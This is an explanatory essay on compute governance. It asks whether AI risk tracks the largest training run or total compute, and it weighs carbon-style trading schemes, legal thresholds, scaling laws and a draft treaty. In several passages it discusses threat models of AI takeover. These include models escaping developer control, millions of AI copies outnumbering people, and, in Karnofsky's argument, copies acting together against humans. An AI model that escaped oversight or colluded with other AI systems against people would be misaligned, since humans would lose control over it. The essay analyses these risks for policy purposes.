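# Does AI risk scale with the largest training run or with total compute?

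## Training runs, total compute and tradable allowances

Compute is the computing work used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI models need enormous amounts of it, and chips and data centres are easier to count than ideas. A few researchers have therefore suggested that governments cap compute and let firms or states trade shares of the cap, much as power stations trade carbon permits. Whether such trading is safe depends on how compute creates catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

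Suppose ten firms each hold an allowance, a permit to use a stated amount of compute, for 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) a year. If seven of them sell their whole allowance to an eighth, the buyer holds 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the other two firms still hold 10^26 each. The total is still 10^27 FLOP, but the largest training run possible under the cap is now eight times as large. The sale could therefore raise the risk if risk scales with the largest training run, but not if it scales with total compute.

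When one firm buys compute allowances from others, the total doesn't change, so a regulator who tracks only the total has nothing to record. But the buyer can now attempt a training run that was too large for any firm before the trade. It could instead run many more copies of a model it already has, or try many more experiments to develop a better one. These uses may carry quite different dangers, and a regulator needs some knowledge of what firms do with compute to tell them apart.

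### What firms do with compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the process of finding good values for them, usually on thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. It starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. One model can run as many separate instances at once, called copies.

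FLOP measure how much work the chips have done, whatever their speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the figure to the distance a car has travelled. Two rules of thumb give a rough count:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

When a model processes a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

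A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, and then 4 × 10^11 FLOP for every token it processes. Its total inference compute matches its pretraining compute once it has processed 60 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. A hundred million people each using 10,000 tokens a day would reach that point in two months. With 8 × 10^26 FLOP, the buyer in the opening case could train about 33 such models, or instead run two thousand trillion tokens through one it already had.

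These rules are approximations. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the calculation. Reinforcement learning fits the first rule badly because much of the work is generating attempts, which is effectively inference.

There is also no agreed standard for what "training compute" covers, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which finds that most estimates count only the final pretraining run. For comparing models, and for most legal purposes, it is more useful to count all the compute that goes into one model, including reinforcement learning. That figure still leaves out a lot. Developers also use compute for experiments and abandoned attempts, and to run existing models that write code and generate data for the next one. Together with training, this makes up a developer's research compute,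 some of which never appears in any single model's total.

### Why carbon permits can change hands safely

Cap-and-trade comes from pollution control. A government caps the total amount of a pollutant that firms may emit, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets firms trade them. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of carbon dioxide for €20 and another only for €80. If permits sell for €50, the first factory makes €30 by cutting an extra tonne and selling its permit, and the second saves €30 by buying that permit instead of cutting a tonne itself. The trade leaves total emissions unchanged. The European Union has run such a market since 2005. At first there were too many permits and the price crashed, but regulators tightened the cap, and Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, puts the fall in covered emissions at roughly 47%.

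The trade does no harm to the climate because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and stays there for a long time. A tonne emitted in Poland causes the same warming as a tonne emitted in Portugal, and a hundred tonnes from one chimney cause the same warming as one tonne from each of a hundred chimneys.

Mercury is different because some of it settles near the plant that emits it. If one plant buys its neighbours' permits, the people downwind are exposed to more mercury even though total emissions have not changed. Anyone who proposes to trade compute allowances has to decide, or at least assume, which of the two pollutants compute resembles.

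### The unit in existing law

Existing law counts compute one model at a time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the model's provider then takes on extra duties for "systemic risk". The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, includes the recent Digital Omnibus amendments and keeps this threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it. The compute count includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic training data.

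The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes in that total any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to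 update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement of 18 November, recommends going further in California, with mandatory safety standards, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of this is law yet. The cap would limit a kind of research activity instead of singling out models by their size.

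For now, a developer that crosses one of these thresholds must assess risks, publish documents and report serious incidents, but none of the thresholds caps the compute it may use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards. But it is a crude filter. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the reasoning that a specialised model can be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute.

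A per-model count also misses compute spread across several models. A developer could train ten separate models on 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, using 9 × 10^25 in all, and each would stay under the EU threshold, though the Commission could still choose to designate one of them. Inference for customers doesn't count either, however many people use the model. SB 53 does extend somewhat beyond training. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally, but only once a model crosses the 10^26 threshold. California's legislature seems to have known that this threshold might prove inadequate, since it wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

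### Two published trading schemes

Two proposals from early 2026 would go further than a threshold and make compute tradable. They cap opposite halves of it.

Christoph's scheme, which the World Economic Forum published in February, covers training. A regulator uses compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are "high-stakes". It then caps the total compute available for those runs in a given period and issues permits, in units of compute, that developers can trade. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the scheme. The stated aim is to make compliance cheaper than evasion without policing every run in real time.

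Unlike a carbon market, the scheme weights permits by risk. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and their assessment sets a multiplier on the permits that the developer needs. Christoph gives no numbers, but if the multiplier were 0.5 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, then for a run of 10^26 FLOP the first would need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the second would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26. The hope is that safety work will save developers money instead of being just a public-relations claim.

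As a side effect, which the article doesn't discuss, the cap now limits the weighted total of compute instead of the physical total. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, they could together use twice as much compute as the cap appears to allow. A developer with good safeguards can also do a larger run on the same permits. That may well be the right trade-off, but it depends heavily on whether evaluators can tell good safeguards from bad ones in a model that nobody has built yet.

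Christoph's reasons are mostly about incentives and measurement. Safety spending is largely discretionary, and voluntary commitments have not changed what firms gain by skimping on it. Cloud providers already meter and bill compute, whereas judgements about a model's capabilities are subjective. Permit auctions would also raise money, which could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that have none. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that firms might split their workloads to stay below the thresholds, but gives less attention to concentration. He criticises the concentration of frontier development in a handful of firms, yet he also wants the market to send scarce compute to the "highest-value uses" and sets no limit on how many permits one developer may hold. If the largest laboratory is the highest bidder, the market would produce the sale in the opening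 case.

Bornstein and Bedi published the other scheme in January 2026 and revised it in May. They are concerned with efficiency and sustainability, and argue that the industry's habit of scaling everything up has raised energy use and priced out academics and smaller companies. They would cap inference for consumers and leave training uncapped, because they say a blanket cap would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Inference also brings in most of the revenue of companies such as OpenAI, and they cite research that it accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions.

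Bornstein and Bedi would issue allowances every year, and would give them out free because firms that had to pay might move abroad. Only companies above a certain level of FLOP use would need them. Each company's share would be the product of three numbers: its recent usage, a benchmark for how much power an operation should need, and an adjustment that a regulator can use to penalise dirty energy, past violations or monopolistic conduct. Because shares depend on recent usage, a large incumbent would start with far more than a newcomer. Bornstein and Bedi defend this by arguing that equal shares would force the incumbent to turn users away. A company with a surplus could sell it or save it for a later year.

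They support the idea with a small model. A company that uses x FLOP gets better performance as x grows, with diminishing returns that a constant k describes, and pays a cost a for each operation. With no scheme in place its best choice is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now let allowances trade at a price b per operation. Every operation the company performs is one it must buy or can no longer sell, so the price acts as an extra running cost, and the best choice becomes

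x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is always smaller. If k is 1 and the allowance price equals the running cost, usage falls by about 29%.

The algebra is sound, but it shows little more than that companies use less of something when its price rises. The model leaves out training, and nothing in the scheme would stop a company from using the freed chips for a training run. Bornstein and Bedi also define allowances in units of power, so the compute an allowance covers depends on the efficiency of a company's hardware. If its chips come to need half the power per operation, the same allowance covers twice the compute. This is a sensible way to limit electricity use, but it lets the amount of AI in use grow unless the regulator lowers the benchmark as fast as the hardware improves.

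Neither scheme matches the cap in the opening case, which covers all AI compute regardless of use. Christoph exempts inference and any experiment too small to count as high-stakes, while Bornstein and Bedi exempt all compute used to make a model. Each unit fits some accounts of the danger better than others.

### Three views of the risk

On the largest-run view, catastrophic risk depends mainly on the biggest single training run, because new and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear there first. On the total-compute view, it depends mainly on all the compute in use, whoever holds it, because that determines how many copies of a model can run, how much work they can do and how widely their capabilities spread. On the research-compute view, it depends mainly on how much compute is used to improve models, across all runs and experiments, because the largest run is only the last step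 of a much longer search.

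## The case that the largest training run sets the risk

The argument that the largest training run sets the risk starts from a regularity in how language models learn. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over a body of text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always splits its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, has a loss of about 2.3. If it splits its probability among five, the loss is about 1.6.

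As developers spend more compute on training, loss falls along a smooth curve, provided they divide the extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Researchers call these curves scaling laws, and teams led by Jared Kaplan in 2020 and Jordan Hoffmann in 2022 did the best-known work on them. A common way to write one is

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

- L(C) is the loss on text that the model has not seen before.
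- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- C₀ is a constant, also in FLOP, that sets the scale of the curve.
- α is a small positive number that determines how fast the loss falls.

Researchers estimate E, C₀ and α from smaller runs and extend the curve to larger ones. If α is 0.05, the buyer in the opening case, who has eight times the compute, cuts the part of the loss above E by about 10%. Each further 10% cut requires another eightfold increase in compute.

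*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the loss curve for Anthropic's models. A month earlier, OpenAI had published one for its models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss falls over time on both curves, though better methods probably account for some of the fall.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the whole argument assumes that scaling laws will keep holding for the largest models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. Belfield adds that the case for focusing on these runs would weaken if the scaling laws failed, developers couldn't get enough electricity to one site, or methods improved so much that developers no longer needed huge runs.

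### From lower loss to a dangerous ability

Regulators care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and the loss curve is much less help in predicting abilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a detailed defence of compute as a regulatory measure, acknowledge that the link between loss and ability is uneven. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, but on some tasks performance fell as models grew and recovered only at still larger sizes, and on others it seemed to jump.

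Some of these jumps come from how people score the tasks. Suppose a laboratory task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 12% of the time, at 95% it does so 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. The model has improved steadily, but anyone who counts only completed tasks sees little progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. A finer measure might give some warning, though Heim and Koessler point out that finding the right one is itself hard.

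A developer planning a record run can forecast the model's loss fairly well but its abilities only poorly. If a dangerous ability requires a lower loss than anyone has yet reached, no smaller run with the same methods will produce it. It will first appear in the largest run, and nobody will have dealt with it before. Belfield notes that developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen the model.

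Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* uses the term "anticipated" risks for dangers that today's models don't pose but the next ones may. Developers would learn about as much about these risks from one run of 10^26 FLOP as from ten. A single run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model trained with more compute than any yet tested.

The last step is that one such model may be enough for a catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the starkest reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They argue that, for now, people can test methods of controlling AI only on models too weak to take over. The first model strong enough to take over will be the first real test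 of those methods, and if they fail there will be no second attempt. This step is less secure for misuse, because someone also has to obtain the model and carry out the attack.

### Why regulators count training compute

If the largest training run sets the risk, regulators need to identify that run in advance. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for this purpose. It tracks risk because models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss and greater ability. Developers have good reason to estimate it accurately before a run that will use tens of thousands of chips, and cloud providers can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

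Training compute is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model much weaker, but cutting its training compute does make it weaker if the methods stay the same. And because cost rises with compute, a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip prices.

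The obvious objection is that compute is a poor measure of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", and Koessler co-wrote the defence above. Compute is only loosely linked to loss, and loss to the ability to do harm. The second link depends partly on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society copes with attacks.

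They answer that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, and that the models it catches should then be tested to determine which safeguards those models need. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. Transformer adds that without a filter, every new model would need those tests, and only the largest companies could afford them.

This works for a threshold that triggers scrutiny, which is mostly how existing laws use one, but much less well for a cap. Koessler and colleagues say that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, but a cap on training does exactly that. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large models does little harm if the threshold turns out to be wrong, whereas restrictions on deployment require carefully weighing costs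 and benefits.

Supporters of a pause have a stronger defence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against using evaluations as the main threshold, because evaluators can't test for failures that nobody has thought of. That leaves compute as the main threshold, even though it is a crude one. Anyone who uses the largest-run view to justify a cap needs an argument like this, because the filter defence can't justify one.

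### What has changed since 2024

When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so they advised regulators to count pretraining compute alone. They also doubted that later stages of training would improve a model as much as several generations of scaling.

Reinforcement learning has made that advice look dated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its own capability index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024.

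Kaplan's post contains evidence that ability and pretraining loss have come apart. The Japanese news site oaoage lists some of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), including these for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A regulator who looked only for the lowest loss would have picked GPT-4.5 from the table and missed the most capable model.

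People who hold the largest-run view can respond by counting reinforcement learning as part of the run, as the laws in California and the EU already do. That seems right, but it weakens the first step of the argument, because the scaling laws Heim and Koessler relied on describe pretraining and don't show what a given amount of reinforcement learning will add.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still wants to base limits partly on loss. In November 2026 he proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, and that no laboratory cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. This is a newer form of the largest-run view, because it restricts the most advanced model but not the amount of AI in use. Kaplan calls the proposal a valuable contribution but sees drawbacks. According to oaoage, one is that developers can shift the loss figure by changing the make-up of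 training or the format of the test. Another is that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute predicts risk well enough to serve even as a threshold. Bigger models often perform worse than smaller ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performs far worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and techniques such as giving a model tools, many of which take little or no extra training compute.

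Hooker also argues that scaling laws have been shown to hold only for loss. Forecasts of particular abilities are erratic, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models. Hooker says nobody has given a good reason for setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, but a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing markedly more dangerous than its predecessors.

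Much of this is correct, but less of it counts against the largest-run view than Hooker suggests. Falcon 180B came out in 2023 and Llama-3 in 2024, so the comparison sets newer methods against older ones. The largest-run view is about which model does something first, using the methods available at the time. Transformer wrote in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The comparison also considers only parameter counts, but a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a much larger one.

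Hooker's point about unpredictable abilities arguably supports the opposing view, because if nobody can predict what a model will be able to do with ten times the compute, that is a reason to be careful about the training run. Scher and colleagues use the same uncertainty to argue for conservative limits. Heim and Koessler reply more narrowly that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which only start an inquiry.

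The criticism of fixed compute thresholds is stronger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 will have passed 10^25, which could be more than a regulator can handle. Developers can also get a capable model while staying under a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a developer might also make up for a smaller training run with more inference.

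Heim and Koessler concede that it isn't obvious how to adjust the threshold. As methods improve, a regulator has to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities, but doing so also covers more and more small developers.

Hooker would have regulators examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. This is a sensible filter, but it wouldn't work as a cap, because there is a top 5% every year whether or not any model in it is dangerous. The index would also need good tests of ability, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

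### A treaty that limits the largest run

The strictest application of the view is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do. But nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit compute:

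- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** States ban the training run.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** The developer reports the run in advance, opens its code and data to inspection, and uses only techniques on an approved list. US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, although the commentary on this article speaks of reporting without approval.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** Anyone may train without oversight.
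- **Further training of an existing model:** States ban anything above 10^23 FLOP.
- **Chips:** Owners must keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility.

The ban begins at a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, somewhat below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The separate limit on further training exists because 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP already existed in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The coalition can't recall those models, but it can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

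The limit on chips follows from how long a small cluster would take to reach the compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore get into the monitored range but would struggle to reach the banned one.

The draft restricts total compute much less strictly. Owners may keep running existing models under supervision, and factories may keep making chips, though the coalition could limit production to stop a state from stockpiling chips in order to rush to superintelligence. One of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite is a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which similarly capped the size of each underground nuclear test, at 150 kilotons, but not the number of tests.

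But Scher and colleagues don't think limiting the size of runs is enough. They would also restrict research into better general training methods, ways to train across unmonitored sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Enforcement would rely on whistleblower protection, auditors inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers. They think this may be feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total.

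Scher and colleagues restrict research because algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained from a given amount of compute, keeps rising. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would achieve what 10^24 FLOP achieves today, and 16 unmonitored chips could finish it in nine days. A single advance can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold. An approach quite different from today's might need far less still.

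This is a large concession, because if a ban on large runs fails without a ban on research, the danger depends on the compute in the largest run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and a FLOP limit restricts only the compute. Heim and Koessler call this product effective compute and consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. With efficiency tripling every year, a regulator would have to cut the FLOP limit by two-thirds annually to hold the capability of the largest permitted run steady.

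Scher and colleagues also concede that their approach depends on acting early. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, stopping the next large run won't stop people from using that model, so governments would have to control inference as well as training. That would be more invasive, and they accept that it might be impossible. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference alone. That judgment is harder to rely on now, given the rapid gains in research-related abilities that Kinniment and colleagues reported fifteen months later.

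## The case that total compute in use sets the risk

A trained model on a disk harms no one, however much compute went into it. Before it can write malware or run a warehouse, someone has to load it onto chips, and each copy occupies chips for as long as it works. On the total-compute view, the danger comes from the copies that are running, and inference compute limits how many there are, how fast they work and how long they can think about each problem. All of these draw on one budget:

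inference compute per second ≈ copies × tokens per second × 2 × active parameters

With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can run twice as many copies of a model by halving their speed. It can also let each copy spend ten times as many tokens on a problem, but then each copy solves a tenth as many problems. To run more copies without slowing them down, or spend more tokens per problem without solving fewer problems, it needs more chips or a model that uses less compute. A cap on total compute therefore limits how much work AI can do in a year, whoever owns the chips.

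### How many copies a training run could pay for

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, and a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters.

- Training takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the run covers about 3.3 × 10^13 tokens.
- Inference takes 2 × 5 × 10^11 = 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same compute generates 10^14 tokens.
- A copy that works at 10 tokens a second without a break gets through about 3.2 × 10^8 tokens in a year.
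- Dividing 10^14 by 3.2 × 10^8 gives roughly 300,000 copies running for a year.

If training took 100 days, the same chips could then run about 1.2 million copies of the model at once, provided they were as efficient at inference as at training.

Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. With a working year of 250 days, the 10^14 tokens in the example are worth very different amounts of labour:

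| Basis for one day of human work | Tokens per day | Working years in 10^14 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | about 1.7 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low estimate | 800,000 | 500,000 |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, high estimate | 8 million | 50,000 |

The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest. A government that caps total compute to limit the AI workforce would therefore have only loose control over its size.

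Epoch AI combines both methods and estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks the models can already do. Epoch puts OpenAI's inference capacity at about 10^25 FLOP a day, so every ten days the company could use as much compute running models as California's threshold for training one.

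Worldwide capacity is much larger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000, as an agent's might. At 10 output tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 2 billion copies in the first case and 50 million in the second. The simple rule of two operations per parameter doesn't capture this fortyfold difference because it leaves out the work of reading long inputs and moving data in and out of the chips' memory.

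The capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the number of copies that could be run rises more than a hundredfold in four years, even if nobody trains a larger model. On the view that the largest training run sets the risk, the risk would not change over those four years.

### The workforce behind a large run

In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of only human ability would be dangerous enough, because they could outnumber people and control more resources. Most earlier writers had worried about an AI far cleverer than any person. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. That number of copies is about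 a thousand times the figure in the example above, because he used a forecast in which training takes far more computing power relative to running a copy.

The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and do research on running more copies on each chip. One objection is that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so none could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. If he is right, compute is like carbon dioxide in that the total matters and not who uses it, so a sale of allowances changes nothing important. But his reply works only if copies belonging to rivals would act together against people. Karnofsky assumes they would and puts off explaining why.

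In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using about 6% of its compute. Together, those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people, the same number as in Amodei's example.

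All three start from the compute of one leading developer, so they link the total-compute view to the largest-run view. A developer with enough chips for the largest run can also use them to run a very large workforce of AI copies, at least until the next run starts. But each copy of a bigger model takes more compute to run. Developers usually use extra training compute to increase parameters and training tokens by the same factor. The buyer in the opening case has 8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times as much as the run in the example used, and would therefore train a model with about 2.8 times as many parameters. The same amount of compute would run about 900,000 copies of the new model for a year, or 2.5 million copies of the old one.

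Which of the two is the greater threat depends on how much better the new model is. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* offers a simple formula for the output of an AI workforce:

output ∝ I × T^c

- I is the compute used to run the model.
- T is the compute used to train it.
- c describes how far extra training can stand in for inference, and is probably near 1, though the estimates are rough.

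If c is 1, a developer that doubles both gets four times the output, because it has twice as much compute to run copies on and uses each unit twice as well. The formula measures useful output, which isn't the same as danger, and it holds only within limits. Still, it is hard to believe that either quantity alone sets the risk when a developer with many chips and a weak model gets little done, as does one with an excellent model and almost no chips.

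### When thinking longer replaces training

The link between a large training run and a large workforce weakens if models' ability comes from long thinking. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined this possibility in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had recently shown that more inference could improve answers. Ord asks what happens if most of the growth in compute goes into inference while people are using the model.

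One effect is that fewer copies of the first human-level systems could run at once. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference to reach a given standard, the chips that trained it can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The 300,000 copies in the example would do the work of 3,000. (The 1% is rough, because a model that reached the same standard through pretraining would probably be larger, so each copy would also need more compute.) Each tenfold increase in inference may also raise the cost of the work up to tenfold, so the first system to match a human professional might cost more than the professional's wages. Researchers could then study such systems, and politicians could see them demonstrated, before companies could afford to use them widely.

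Ord also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to matter less. Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for inference, so the download doesn't save them much if inference makes up most of the cost. The same is true for someone who steals a model's weights.

Ord (2025) says only that the value of open or stolen weights would fall "somewhat" in the October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, and adds an important exception. A terrorist who wants information about a biological weapon doesn't need to run the model at scale. A few very long attempts may be enough, and if long thinking makes up for weaker training, more models become good enough to help. Total compute is a poor guide to this danger, since the attempts would use too little of it to stand out from the ordinary traffic of any large data centre.

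Inference scaling makes training thresholds awkward to apply. The February essay suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user increased inference ten-thousandfold. Such a model would belong below a legal threshold for ordinary use, but above it for the few questions given that much inference. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to make good use of long thinking, and admits that this would complicate the rules.

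Ord thought in February that inference scaling could break training-compute thresholds, but by October wrote only that it could complicate them. The gains from inference scaling often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a reply to Ord, also finds that inference scaling does not completely break the thresholds.

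Ord's argument makes the total-compute view more plausible, though less frightening in the short run, because fewer capable copies would be running on the day a model is finished. It also implies that the amount of highly capable work in the world depends on how much inference compute people can buy, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Inference compute would also be harder for inspectors to track, because a company can spread it over many smaller data centres, whereas a training run works best in one place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI, so inspectors who visited only the leading laboratories would miss most of it.

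### Handing work and decisions to AI

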